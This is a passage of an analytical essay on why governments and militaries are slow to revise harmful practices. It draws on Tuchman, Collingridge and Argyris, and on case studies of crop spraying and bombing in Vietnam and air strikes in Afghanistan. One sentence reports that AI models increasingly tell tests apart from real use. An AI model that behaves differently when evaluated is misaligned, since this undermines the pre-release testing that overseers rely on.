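# How governments, militaries and AI developers revise harmful practices once the costs become visible

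## When a practice works against the aims of those who use it

Governments, armed forces and companies sometimes adopt a system, weapon or procedure and later find that the harm it does undermines their purpose in using it. Examples include the American destruction of crops in South Vietnam in the 1960s, Australia's automated collection of welfare debts, and several practices at AI companies since 2025. Some of these practices ended within days, while others continued for years after people inside the organisation had evidence against them.

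In her popular book *The March of Folly* (1984), the historian Barbara Tuchman defined folly as the pursuit of policy contrary to the self-interest of the state or constituency involved. She set three conditions for it, which Strether (2022) quotes in *A Review of Barbara Tuchman's "The March of Folly"*. People at the time must have seen that the policy was counter-productive, a feasible alternative must have existed, and the policy must have belonged to a group and outlasted any one political lifetime. Her publisher, Penguin Random House, lists her main cases as the Trojan War, the Renaissance popes, Britain's loss of its American colonies and the United States in Vietnam.

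*The March of Folly (1984) by Barbara Tuchman*, a review on a University of Sydney website, calls the book "a glib festival of hindsight" and objects that it never explains why governments persist. The charge of hindsight is a little unfair, since Tuchman wrote her first condition to guard against it. The lack of an explanation is a more serious problem. To explain why a government persisted, a historian needs a record of who knew what, when they knew it and what they could have done about it. Tuchman's third condition also makes an explanation harder to find, because it excludes every practice that an organisation dropped quickly and so leaves nothing to compare the slow reversals with.

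### Three kinds of cost

A deployment practice is a repeated way of using a system, weapon or procedure in the real world. A single bomb on the wrong house is an accident, but if the standing rules for calling in aircraft keep leading to such strikes, following those rules is a practice, and a commander can rewrite the rules.

Suppose a city pays a heating subsidy to poor households and, to save money, buys software to catch false claims. Each year the software compares claims with tax records and sends 10,000 letters, each demanding £200 back, so the fraud team reports £2 million recovered. But 3,000 households appeal, and at £600 of staff time each, the appeals cost £1.8 million. The city loses 2,400 of them and refunds £480,000. The software costs another £100,000, so the city spends £2.38 million a year to bring in £2 million, a loss of £380,000.

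Meanwhile, households that owed nothing have paid up or gone without heat, which is a harm to outsiders. If newspapers or lawyers take an interest, the city's reputation or legal position suffers too. The £380,000 is a harm to the organisation's own aims, because it sets back the purpose of the practice, whatever else is wrong with it. These harms can occur separately, since a check could lose money for years without press coverage, and an unlawful check could make a profit.

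The last figure is still open to dispute. The check pays for itself if fear of the letters deters £500,000 of false claims, and the fraud team will argue that it does. Nobody can find that amount in the accounts, because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the letters. A commander who argues that the soldiers saved by air strikes outnumber the enemies the strikes create relies on the same kind of estimate.

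It can be unclear whose aims count. Strether thinks Tuchman's definition rests on a category error, since states and constituencies do not have selves. He adds that the voters whom Tammany Hall, New York's old party machine, looked after might not have shared the reformers' view that its graft was against the public interest. This difficulty is real but manageable, because organisations usually write down what a practice is for, in a statute, a budget or an order, and an outsider can compare the results with that text. The private interests of the people in charge are separate from that stated purpose. The head of the fraud team may be promoted because of the £2 million figure while the city loses money.

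### From first use to later fate

Six events make up the history of such a practice, and each has a date, or at least a rough one:

1. First use, when the organisation begins to apply the practice regularly.
2. First evidence inside, when someone who works for the organisation notices or records the harm. In the invented city this might be an appeals clerk who sees, in the second month, that four appeals in five succeed.
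3. First evidence outside, when journalists, courts, researchers or the people harmed bring the harm to light.
4. Recognition, when people with authority over the practice accept that it causes the harm.
5. Revision, when the practice changes, by anything from a new rule or a narrower use to complete withdrawal.
6. Later fate: whether the change lasts, or the organisation waters it down or brings the practice back.

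Delay is the time between when an institution first has internal evidence that a practice is causing harm and when it revises the practice. Counting from first use would blame people for failing to act on something nobody yet knew. Outsiders sometimes notice the harm before the institution does, and the institution may never recognize it.

A long time can pass between the first evidence of a problem and its recognition, even when nobody is hiding anything. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" to describe how responsibility is diluted when many people share a decision. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that knowledge is diluted too, so no single person knows enough to see that something must change. In the city, the clerk knows how many appeals succeed, an accountant knows how much staff time they take, and the fraud team knows what the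 letters demand. The loss becomes visible only when somebody puts the figures together, and that person may have no power over the software.

Recognizing a fault in a practice does not repair it, and military staffs have built this distinction into their procedures. NATO's *Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022) states, "A lesson is not learned until something changes in the way we operate". Under the procedure described on NATO's website, an observation with a known root cause and a proposed remedy is called a "Lesson Identified". A senior body, the Tasking Authority, decides whether to accept the remedy and, if it does, orders another body to carry it out. The observation becomes a "Lesson Learned" only after someone has put the remedy into effect and, where necessary, checked the result. Getting from the first label to the second is evidently hard, since the alliance's 2010 conference on the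 subject took it up as one of two apparent "major stumbling blocks" in the process.

An organisation can also revise a practice without recognising that it did harm. For example, a court may order the city to stop sending letters, and the city may obey while insisting that the check was sound. Officials who never accepted that the letters did harm have little reason not to try something similar later, so what happens to a practice after it is revised should be dated separately.

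### The Collingridge dilemma

Some delay comes from timing alone. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people could easily control a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. A technology's effects become visible as people build it, spread it and work it into economic and social life, and those same steps make it hard to change.

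Collingridge called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. In the invented city the control cost starts low, because in the first month somebody only has to switch off the software. Three years later the city has dismissed the staff who used to check claims by hand, has written the £2 million into its budget, and may owe refunds to thousands of households that paid without appealing. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also described obstacles other than money, which later writers tend to skip. Competitors can become so fixed on perfecting one technology that they stop looking at alternatives. Experts with a stake in it can deflect criticism, especially where outside scrutiny is weak. Collingridge also traced the effects of size in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, where long lead times and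 specialised infrastructure made mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

Collingridge did not think the problem insoluble, a point that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also makes. He advised keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs when nobody can tell what a correction would cost, and choosing technologies in which people can find a mistake quickly and survive it with little loss. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology was established. Genus and Stirling criticise him for leaving out the politics, because he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected or how those people could prevail over more powerful ones. This omission is serious for harmful practices because the people affected may have evidence that the organisation lacks.

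Governments that want to regulate AI now face a related problem. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their version gives more weight to the danger of acting early, because an ineffective rule adopted in haste can also become entrenched and hard to remove. They also report that testing before release has become less reliable, as models more often distinguish tests from real use. Where testing is unreliable, the first evidence of harm is more likely to come from the public than from the laboratory.

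Collingridge was writing about societies that try to steer whole technologies. An organisation that revises its own practice has an easier job in one respect, because it already has authority over that practice. If the practice runs on software that engineers can return to last week's version in an afternoon, reversing it also takes almost no technical work. When such an organisation still takes months, the cause must be something else, perhaps contracts and budgets, or perhaps escalation of commitment, the tendency of people to put more resources into a failing course of action because they are responsible for choosing it.

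### Correcting the action and questioning the goal

Even when evidence reaches the right people, they can make the wrong correction. In the 1970s, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished between single-loop and double-loop learning. Argyris (1982) explains the difference with a thermostat in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, but it cannot examine whether 68 is the right setting. Single-loop learning is this kind of correction within a fixed goal. Double-loop learning begins when people question the goal or the measure used to represent it.

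The fraud team in the invented city has a target of £2 million in repayment demands. When demands fall short one year, the team loosens the software's matching rule and sends more letters. This is single-loop learning, and the team may do it very well. But if the letters double to 20,000 and appeals rise in proportion, the team can report £4 million in demands while the city's loss grows from £380,000 to £660,000. Double-loop learning starts when someone asks why the city counts demands and proposes counting the money left after refunds and the cost of staff time.

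The size of a revision is a poor guide to which kind of learning produced it. The city could scrap the software, buy a rival product and keep the old target without learning anything about it. Changing one line in the monthly report might involve more learning about the target.

Argyris believed that most organisations suppress double-loop inquiry, often without realising it. Errors are much harder to correct when the correction would get a department into trouble than when it threatens nobody. Information also changes as it moves up the organisation, because local staff know particular cases in detail while senior managers, who cannot absorb all that detail, work from totals. Staff who expect to be blamed unfairly because of those totals may withhold information or doctor it.

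Argyris gives the example of a large newspaper whose top managers constantly competed with one another. They asked for a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system, expecting these to calm the rivalry. A year later some errors had gone, but the new system hid the harder ones, and the managers who had most strongly resisted working on the rivalry admitted that it had become more difficult to deal with. Argyris was the newspaper's consultant, so his account illustrates the claim better than it proves it, though he says his model of learning fitted every organisation he and Schön had studied.

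### When the harm pays

The main objection to arguing from self-interest is that some harmful practices benefit those who use them. If only 400 households in the invented city appealed instead of 3,000, with the same success rate, the appeals would cost £240,000 in staff time and £64,000 in refunds, and the city would come out about £1.6 million ahead. The letters would be no more accurate, but the households would be less able to contest them, perhaps because they are old or ill, or cannot read the letter. An argument from the city's budget therefore protects people roughly in proportion to the trouble they can make, which is a poor basis for protecting anyone. It can even lead to the wrong remedy, since a city can spend less on appeals by shortening the deadline for making them. When a harmful practice is profitable, someone has to argue that the city has no right to the money, or get a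 court to rule that it doesn't.

People also don't reliably act on their interests when the harm is plain. Adam Smith, who saw self-interest as one motive among several, thought that Britain would gain by giving up its American colonies but was unlikely to do it. In a passage that *The Secret History of Self-Interest* quotes, he wrote that such sacrifices are "always mortifying to the pride of every nation". He explained slaveholding similarly, arguing that landowners enjoyed domineering over others enough to pay for it.

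A partial reply is that Smith also supposed common prudence usually governs most people of every class. An argument addressed to prudence can move officials who have repeatedly set aside the moral case. The head of the fraud team can check such an argument by adding up figures the city already keeps, whether or not he agrees that poor households deserve better treatment.

Law can extend the argument to profitable harms by removing the profit. Strether contrasts Tuchman with a passage from James Madison's *Federalist* 51 on designing public offices so that the officeholder's private interest serves the public. A legislature could do something similar here by making the city pay £200 for every wrong letter. If four letters in five are wrong, the penalty comes to £1.6 million a year, which cancels the city's profit from households that never appealed.

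## Crop spraying and bombing in South Vietnam, 1961 to 1971

From 1962 to 1971 American aircraft sprayed herbicides on farmland in South Vietnam to deny food to the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents fighting the American-backed government in Saigon. American aircraft also bombed the countryside, in part to break the insurgency. Meanwhile the American and South Vietnamese governments were trying to win rural people over to Saigon's side, an effort they called pacification. The spraying and bombing destroyed the crops and homes of some of those people.

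### Denying food to the Viet Cong

President John F. Kennedy approved the use of herbicides in November 1961 as a limited experiment. South Vietnamese forces had to take part, and the American embassy, the American military command and the Saigon government each had to approve every mission. Most of the spraying stripped leaves from forests where the insurgents hid. Crop destruction was a smaller programme, which began with a test in Phuoc Long province in 1962. *An Evaluation of Chemical Crop Destruction in Vietnam* (Betts and Denton, 1967) put the farmland sprayed at 936 acres in 1962 and 1963 together, 14,050 in 1964, 67,430 in 1965 and 113,335 in 1966. One flight by a converted transport plane could kill nearly every plant on about 300 acres.

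Officials relaxed the early limits as the programme grew, but still had rules about where planes could spray. *Crop Destruction Operations in RVN During CY 1967*, by Warren, Henry and Johnston (1967), describes targets in Viet Cong-controlled areas of provinces short of rice. The three were science advisers at Pacific Command, which oversaw the American command in Vietnam. They also report that, under the joint American and South Vietnamese campaign plan for 1967, spraying was meant to deny food to the Viet Cong and their sympathisers, draw their manpower into farming and weaken them in the sprayed areas.

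### The two RAND studies

In February 1966 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the military, to evaluate the programme. RAND already had staff in South Vietnam interviewing prisoners and defectors. Its researchers finished two classified reports in October 1967. Betts and Denton wrote about food supplies and farmers' attitudes. In *A Statistical Analysis of the U.S. Crop Spraying Program in South Vietnam*, Russo (1967) tried to measure how much rice the Viet Cong had lost.

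Russo had the daily rice rations of 207 former Viet Cong, which he averaged for 16 regions. The averages ran from 441 grams to 875. If spraying was starving the insurgents, rations should have been lower in heavily sprayed regions than in otherwise similar regions that had escaped. He tried several measures of spraying, including the share of rice land destroyed in 1965 and in 1966, and none had a detectable effect. Three ordinary facts about a region accounted for 94 percent of the variation:

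ration = −370 + 1300*a* − 846 log₁₀*a* + 752 log₁₀*b* − 0.75*d*

Here *a* is the tonnes of rice grown per person each year, *b* is the rice grown per hectare, and *d* is the distance in kilometres to the Cambodian or Laotian border, across which the Viet Cong brought in supplies.

Russo then treated spraying as a bad harvest, lowering *a* and *b* by the fraction of the crop destroyed. Planes destroyed about 23 percent of the 1966 crop in Quang Tri, the worst-hit province. According to the equation, this loss cut the ration by only 5 percent, from about 660 grams to 627, although the destroyed rice would have fed the province's Viet Cong for almost five years.

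He estimated that planes destroyed 56,000 tonnes of rice across the ten sprayed regions in 1966, and that this deprived the Viet Cong of 608 tonnes, about 1 percent of the rice destroyed. Some 325,000 civilians lost crops, roughly 535 for every tonne denied to the Viet Cong. The civilians lost an average of 470 grams of rice per person per day, compared with about 10 grams for each of the estimated 158,000 Viet Cong in those regions.

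The Viet Cong could make up for lost crops because they were a small part of the population and could take food from almost all of it. If planes destroy a fraction *D* of the crop, the insurgents can collect as much rice as before by raising their tax rate by a fraction *D*/(1 − *D*). A loss of 10 percent requires a rise of 11 percent, and a loss of half the crop only requires them to double the rate. Russo noted that the Viet Cong had already raised taxes by more than that. Betts and Denton reached the same conclusion from population figures. Allowing for waste, the Viet Cong needed about 3 percent of the country's food, so if half the country's food were lost, they would need 6 percent of the remainder.

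The statistics are weaker than the close fit suggests. Russo had only sixteen data points and chose his equation after trying many others, which tends to make the fit look better than it is. The equation did keep roughly the same form when he dropped the six regions that nobody had sprayed in 1966. The 608 tonnes is also inferred from the equation, and regional averages can hide food shortages in isolated units. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the Viet Cong would have lost only about a ninth of the rice that the planes destroyed.

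Betts and Denton drew on 206 interviews with former Viet Cong and civilians. Eighty-eight percent of their sources reported that people blamed the Americans and the Saigon government for the spraying, and 74 percent described feelings close to hatred. Only 30 percent reported any blame for the Viet Cong. For bombing and shelling, 71 percent reported blame for the Americans and the Saigon government, and 61 percent reported blame for the Viet Cong. Villagers were therefore much more willing to blame the Viet Cong for drawing fire than for the loss of a crop.

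Part of the reason seems to have been how the two governments behaved before and after the spraying. Eight interviewees recalled some warning or explanation, and more than fifty recalled none. Three described villagers who asked Saigon for help and were told it was not responsible because Americans had flown the planes. But the Viet Cong sometimes arranged for families with spare rice to share it. Many people also believed that the spray was poisonous, and interviewees described nausea, cramps and diarrhoea after exposure.

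Most of the interviewees were defectors, and almost all depended on the Saigon government for their safety, so they had little reason to exaggerate complaints against it. However, interviewers did not ask everyone the same questions, and only 16 people addressed whether spraying increased support for the Viet Cong. Half of them said it did. The interviews are therefore quite good evidence that spraying angered farmers, but only slight evidence that it produced recruits. Betts and Denton concluded that the programme "may well be counterproductive" and suggested aid and better explanations if it continued, while Russo thought the government should end it.

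### The military's reply

In November 1967, soon after RAND reported its findings, the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office agreed that wholesale crop spraying failed to deny food to the Viet Cong and turned farmers against the government. The office's monthly articles appear in Thayer's *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (1975). Its analysts could only advise the military, which controlled the planes and disagreed. According to HistoryNet, a popular history site, people from the Pentagon down to field commanders assumed that spraying hurt the insurgents without doing much harm to local people.

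In December Warren and colleagues put together the military case. They plotted the year's 622 crop-spraying flights on maps and placed 76 percent over areas under Viet Cong control and 22 percent over uninhabited land. They also collected captured documents and interrogation reports. In the An Lao Valley the enemy ration had fallen to one cup of rice a day, and 26 fighters had surrendered after spraying combined with propaganda. A training school lost all but 10 of its 150 students because it could not feed them. Other units had sent soldiers to plant mountainside plots too small to be worth spraying.

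This evidence has some value. Russo's averages could not rule out local hunger, and Betts and Denton had heard of small highland units with serious shortages. The RAND studies also concentrated on how much the Viet Cong ate. If insurgents had to spend their time growing or carrying rice, the programme was achieving another of its stated aims, even if they still got enough to eat.

The military's case was much weaker on civilian harm. Warren and colleagues estimated that crop spraying had directly affected one South Vietnamese civilian in 40,000, or about 420 people, and had destroyed 82,700 short tons of rice, nearly 200 tons for each of those people. Soldiers may have grown much of that rice, but Warren and colleagues also described large numbers of civilians leaving sprayed areas. They conceded that they knew of no enemy operation that crop destruction had curtailed. They assumed that hunger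 must have impaired operations by lowering morale, and concluded that the programme was "integral, essential and effective".

Pacific Command also gave a much higher estimate of at most 62,000 people affected. The following March, analysts in the Systems Analysis office still thought RAND's estimate of hundreds of thousands was closer to the truth. They noted that the American command in Vietnam had no systematic, quantitative evaluation of its own programme. Even so, they largely withdrew their November verdict. They now argued that RAND had not evaluated the programme as the command carried it out, and that spraying could not set back pacification in the short run because pacification teams generally avoided the sprayed areas.

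Their one remaining doubt was about any long-term policy that treated all civilians in Viet Cong areas as permanent enemies. Saigon already counted everyone in those areas as Viet Cong, and therefore offered no compensation to farmers whose crops the planes had destroyed on purpose.

The programme's critics faced a higher standard of proof than the command did. The command had destroyed crops for more than five years without measuring how much food this denied to the enemy, yet the programme survived because the critics' own measurements of this were imperfect.

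### How the spraying ended

The American embassy reviewed herbicide policy in 1968, relying on work by Fred Tschirley of the US Department of Agriculture. Tschirley found ecological damage but did not think it was irreversible. The spraying continued after the review.

Toxicity research had more effect. A study for the US National Cancer Institute found that 2,4,5-T, one of the two herbicides in Agent Orange, caused birth defects in laboratory animals. The finding became public in late 1969. In April 1970 the US government restricted 2,4,5-T at home, and the Pentagon suspended Agent Orange in Vietnam. The Systems Analysis office remarked that the government had to settle the toxicity question whatever happened in Vietnam, because American farmers used the same herbicides. Crop destruction still continued for some months, since crews sprayed rice mainly with a different chemical, Agent Blue.

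In 1970 the American Association for the Advancement of Science sent a commission led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to Vietnam. He reported that crop destruction had almost completely failed, because civilians, particularly the highland peoples known as Montagnards, would have eaten nearly all the food it destroyed. In late December, around the time the commission presented its findings, the White House announced that it would phase out herbicide operations. The last spray planes flew in January 1971, and helicopters continued spraying on a small scale until later that year.

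Of these events, the toxicity finding is the most clearly linked to a decision, because the Pentagon gave up its most effective defoliant as a precaution. The commission's publicity probably hastened the end of the rest of the programme, but American troops were already leaving, and the timing alone does not show how much each contributed. The evidence on food and farmers' anger seems to have mattered least. In early 1971 the Systems Analysis office still held that the RAND studies did not show that the programme had failed, though it admitted that it could not yet make a case for the programme's military effectiveness.

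The United States thus ended the practice three years and three months after the RAND reports, without agreeing that it had failed. RAND's work may have had some indirect influence, because Meselson's commission pointed to classified military studies with similar conclusions. In April 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to control vegetation in and around American bases.

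### How a computer graded hamlets

Bombing was a far larger effort than crop spraying. The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam, according to *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017). General William DePuy wanted "more bombs, more shells, more napalm". Others warned that strikes on villages would bring the enemy more recruits. Comparing bombed hamlets with others cannot settle this dispute, because commanders sent aircraft where the insurgency was already strong or growing. So bombed hamlets would have had more Viet Cong even if the bombs had made no difference.

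Dell and Querubin, two economists, got around the problem by using the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the American and South Vietnamese governments began in 1967. At first, American district advisers used their own judgement to grade each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 showed that these grades did not always match conditions well, and the United States hired a consultancy to design a more objective method. From July 1969, advisers answered 169 questions about security, politics and economic life, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade.

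The computer grouped most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic it first treated the five grades as equally likely, then adjusted the odds with each answer by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. This required estimates of how likely each answer was in an A hamlet, in a B hamlet and so on. For one topic the designers got these estimates by surveying field officers. The replies varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest.

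Suppose the answers on one topic give a hamlet a 60 percent chance of being an A, a 30 percent chance of being a B and a 10 percent chance of being a C. An A is worth 5 points, a B 4 and a C 3, so the hamlet scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.5. The computer rounds this up to 5, an A. If slightly worse answers move one percentage point from A to B, the score falls to 4.49 and the hamlet gets a B.

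The computer then combined the rounded topic grades, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. It averaged pairs and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B. A tiny difference on one topic could therefore change the final grade. Planners saw only the final grade for each hamlet, which they used along with enemy movements and friendly troop positions to allocate bombing missions in advance. The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington and from the original answers, which survived on computer tapes because of a lawsuit involving IBM.

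### Comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold

Hamlets just below a threshold were in nearly the same condition as those just above it but got a worse grade. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in the lower-graded hamlets, against an average of 28 percent. Because only rounding separated the two groups, later differences between them are good evidence of what the extra strikes did.

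This reasoning fails if the two groups already differed, or if the grade also influenced something besides bombing. Dell and Querubin found that earlier strikes and earlier Viet Cong attacks were similar on either side of the thresholds. Bombing also did not jump at the thresholds after the 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners. Ground operations, naval attacks and aid teams did not change at the thresholds either.

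Over the rest of the war, falling just below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes by 4.4 percentage points. To estimate the effect of bombing itself, the economists in essence divided the jump in each outcome by the jump in strikes. They then scaled the result to compare no bombing with the average amount, which was strikes in 26 percent of months. That much bombing raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 points, where the average was 38 percent. It raised the chance of an active Viet Cong political organisation by 25 points and of a Viet Cong attack by 9. Bombing also damaged the state the Americans were trying to build. Local governments became 25 points less likely to collect taxes, access to primary school fell by 16 points, and participation in non-communist civic groups fell by 13.

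The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The published standard error gives a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 49 points for guerrilla squads, and the interval for attacks just includes zero. The estimates also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a marginal grade, not to those they would have bombed whatever the grade because they had good intelligence on an important target. The comparison covers only the last years of the war, and the main data on strikes do not separate aircraft from artillery. Many of the outcomes come from the same advisers' questionnaires, although military records and opinion surveys show similar patterns.

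Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. On one side, the US Army relied on heavy firepower. On the other, the Marines put small units into villages and built schools and clinics. Hamlets on the Marine side suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and residents thought better of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. Other differences between the Army and the Marines may have contributed, so this comparison is weaker than the one based on rounding.

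The grading system also compounded the harm. Bombing worsened a hamlet's security, which lowered its grade the next quarter and made further bombing more likely. The system worked like Argyris's thermostat wired in reverse, since each correction moved the hamlet further from the intended level of security. Planners who looked only at the new grade would have seen that the hamlet had become more dangerous, but not that their own strikes had contributed.

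The officials responsible for crop destruction had estimates of its harm from Pentagon-commissioned researchers in 1967, but the planes flew for three more years. Strong causal evidence about the bombing came only decades after American forces left. In 2011 Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas estimated that strikes in September 1969 had increased Viet Cong activity over the following months. To isolate the effect of the bombs, they used Viet Cong activity from just before the strikes. Dell and Querubin object that this earlier activity was probably linked to later activity whether or not bombs fell. The comparison based on rounding avoids that problem, but it appeared only in 2017, although much of the raw data had been on government tapes since the war. Robert Komer, who had directed the pacification agency, wrote in 1970 that full use of the data "may have to be left to the academic community".

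Commanders had warnings about the bombing, since RAND's interviewees had described villagers' anger at it too. But commanders could always answer that the bombs fell where the enemy already was, and nobody at the time had the evidence to show how much of the enemy's strength the bombing had created.

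## Air strikes and civilian deaths in Afghanistan, 2001 to 2014

American and allied forces in Afghanistan relied heavily on aircraft against the Taliban, the Islamist movement they had driven from power in late 2001. A ground commander under fire could request close air support, in which a plane or helicopter attacked the building insurgents were shooting from. In the spring of 2010, a team from Harvard and the American military interviewed troops across the country for the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), now partly declassified. Marines told the team that they had come to depend on air support because it was quick and decisive, and that they used manoeuvre and small arms less than before.

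Between 2007 and mid-2009, air attacks accounted for 60 percent of the civilian deaths caused by American forces. Most of the air attacks that harmed civilians hit or landed beside a compound, the walled group of buildings where many Afghan families live. These attacks killed an average of ten civilians, compared with one when no compound was involved.

The deaths also set back the war effort. The NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) was trying to win support for the Afghan government, much as the Americans had tried to do for the South Vietnamese government. An attack might kill five insurgents but anger enough people to create fifteen more, a problem soldiers called "insurgent math".

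### Karzai's protests and the first directives

President Hamid Karzai was among the first to object. His defence and interior ministers told the study team in 2010 that Karzai felt the Americans had essentially ignored his protests after 2005 and had tried to silence him by bringing up corruption. He became more strident and threatened to restrict American operations.

In June 2007, ISAF's commander, General Dan McNeill, issued a tactical directive acknowledging that when troops hurt civilians or damaged property, "we diminish our effectiveness". He asked units to review their methods. Tactical directives were weaker than the legally binding rules of engagement because they only stated the commander's intent.

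More guidance followed, usually after a disaster. In June 2008, after one incident, US Central Command, which oversaw the war from outside the country, required troops to keep a target positively identified until they fired. In August an air strike killed civilians at Azizabad, in the west, and the next month both ISAF and Central Command issued directives on reporting possible civilian casualties from air strikes. ISAF, by then under General David McKiernan, issued another directive in December. In January 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, told Congress that civilian casualties were "doing us enormous harm". In May a strike at Granai, in Farah province, killed more civilians. The strike was still a national concern in the United States when the Senate considered General Stanley McChrystal as McKiernan's replacement.

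The study team concluded that the guidance had "chased" particular incidents, especially those with many victims or heavy press coverage. As a result, the rules were scattered across many documents, and troops found them hard to manage.

### What the command could count

In late 2008 McKiernan set up a small office, the Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell, to record the harm done by both sides. A unit that hurt a civilian had to report by radio within 4 hours and send a fuller report within 24. If someone had died, a third report was due within 72 hours. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) used the cell's records in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, but treated them as reliable only from January 2009. Some of the records go back to about September 2007, before the date the study team gives for the cell's creation.

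The cell had a handful of staff with little analytic training, and they couldn't check the information units sent them. In February 2010 McChrystal was still asking whether particular units, or units at a certain point in their tour, caused more of the casualties, and nobody could tell him.

Many strikes also went unexamined. Troops said they could not always return to a target to look for victims because of the terrain, enemy activity or a shortage of surveillance aircraft. They assumed they would hear about any casualties because people would bring the wounded to the base. That assumption fails when the victims are all dead, live far away or are afraid of the base. If the box for civilian casualties on a report form starts at zero, a patrol that never looked files the same report as one that searched the site and found nobody hurt. Analysts who add up the forms will then count unexamined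 strikes as harmless and underestimate the civilian casualties from air support.

Different ways of counting also produced very different estimates of the share of harm caused by air strikes. Condra and colleagues attribute only about 6 percent of casualties to air strikes, apparently counting women and children whom ISAF killed or wounded after January 2009. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*'s figure of 60 percent covers deaths caused by American forces from 2007. These differences may explain much of the gap, but a commander who saw only one figure could easily have misjudged what caused most of the harm.

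The command's first accounts were also sometimes wrong. Early in his time in Afghanistan, McChrystal defended his troops' version of several incidents against Afghan allegations, then learned it was wrong and had to apologise.

### The directive of July 2009

McChrystal issued his own tactical directive on 2 July 2009, within weeks of taking command. The releasable parts appear in the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross. They set out these requirements:

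- Leaders at every level had to scrutinise and limit close air support against residential compounds and other places where civilians were likely to be hurt, and to weigh the gain from a strike against its cost in civilian casualties.
- Troops could use air-delivered weapons, artillery and mortars against residential compounds only under a few prescribed conditions, which remain secret.
- Afghan forces, with the support of local authorities, were to lead any entry into an Afghan house.
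- ISAF troops could not enter or fire on mosques and other religious or historical sites except in self-defence.

Commanders could still protect their troops' lives when no other option would counter the threat. McChrystal acknowledged that restraint carried risks for soldiers, but thought alienating the population would bring far greater risks. He argued for restraint mainly as a way to win the war. "The Taliban cannot militarily defeat us," he wrote, "but we can defeat ourselves."

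The study team found that most of the directive repeated earlier ones, including one that a special-operations command had issued in January 2009. An officer who had compared the versions called them practically the same. The team thought the biggest change may have been how persistently McChrystal stressed avoiding civilian casualties. He raised the subject in daily briefings, on visits to units and in public, and apologised in person after major incidents. He told the team that "directives only get you so far" and that troops judged how serious he was by how many questions he asked.

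His subordinates then made the directive part of their routines. One unit met monthly to review recent engagements and aircraft footage, and used the directive to write training scenarios for crews. Pilots began asking ground commanders whether they had seen children, and some asked for the initials of the person who had identified the target. Marines in the south who had once preferred to call in a strike on a compound now treated it as a last resort.

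### Fewer casualties from the air, more at checkpoints

In the first half of 2010, air attacks killed or wounded about half as many civilians as in the first half of 2009. Comparing the same months removes the effect of the winter lull in fighting. Casualties from fixed-wing aircraft fell by 73 percent. Casualties from helicopters fell by only 30 percent, mainly because one attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 killed 23 civilians and wounded 12. Overall casualties from air attacks fell even though there were more troops and more fighting than a year earlier.

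However, the total number of civilians whom the coalition killed or wounded stayed roughly constant through 2009 and the first half of 2010. Casualties rose from ordinary gunfire and from "escalation of force" encounters, in which soldiers give increasingly forceful warnings to someone approaching a checkpoint, convoy or patrol and may finally shoot. By 2010 these encounters were the largest source of ISAF-caused casualties.

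Of 43 such encounters the team examined from early 2010, only four began with clearly hostile behaviour, such as throwing rocks. In nearly all the others, soldiers were trying to find out whether a person was a threat, and took a failure to obey as a sign that he was. But Afghans often did not know what the soldiers wanted. Signals differed between regions and even between patrols. Canadian troops planned to stop cars with a green laser until they asked some Afghans, who were confused because green means go. In another case, soldiers who wanted to cross a road signalled the traffic to stop. When one vehicle kept coming, they escalated until they hurt someone, although they could have waited for it to pass.

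The Marines' equipment was also poorly suited to these encounters. It included plastic shields and shin-guards, which protect against rioters but cannot warn a driver at a distance. ISAF told ground troops to stop firing warning shots, and commanders in the south believed this increased civilian casualties by removing a step before lethal fire.

The coalition caused fewer civilian casualties overall relative to its troop numbers and military activity. This rate is a reasonable measure of whether soldiers were taking more care, but a poor measure of whether the practice still harmed the campaign, because a bereaved family has no reason to resent a death less when more foreign troops are in the country. In polls, more Afghans thought civilian casualties had got worse by the end of 2009 than thought they had improved.

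The study's explanation for the fall in air casualties is plausible but unproven. Casualties fell after the directive and in the area where the guidance was most specific, but several things changed at once. After a strike in Kunduz killed about 30 civilians in September 2009, for example, ISAF tightened its definition of "troops in contact" to stop units from wrongly claiming self-defence when they asked for air support. Nobody can separate the effect of McChrystal's attention from that of the written rules, because no comparable force went without his attention. McChrystal and his successor, General David Petraeus, had also backed the study, although the team had full independence over its conclusions.

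### A special-operations unit changes its methods

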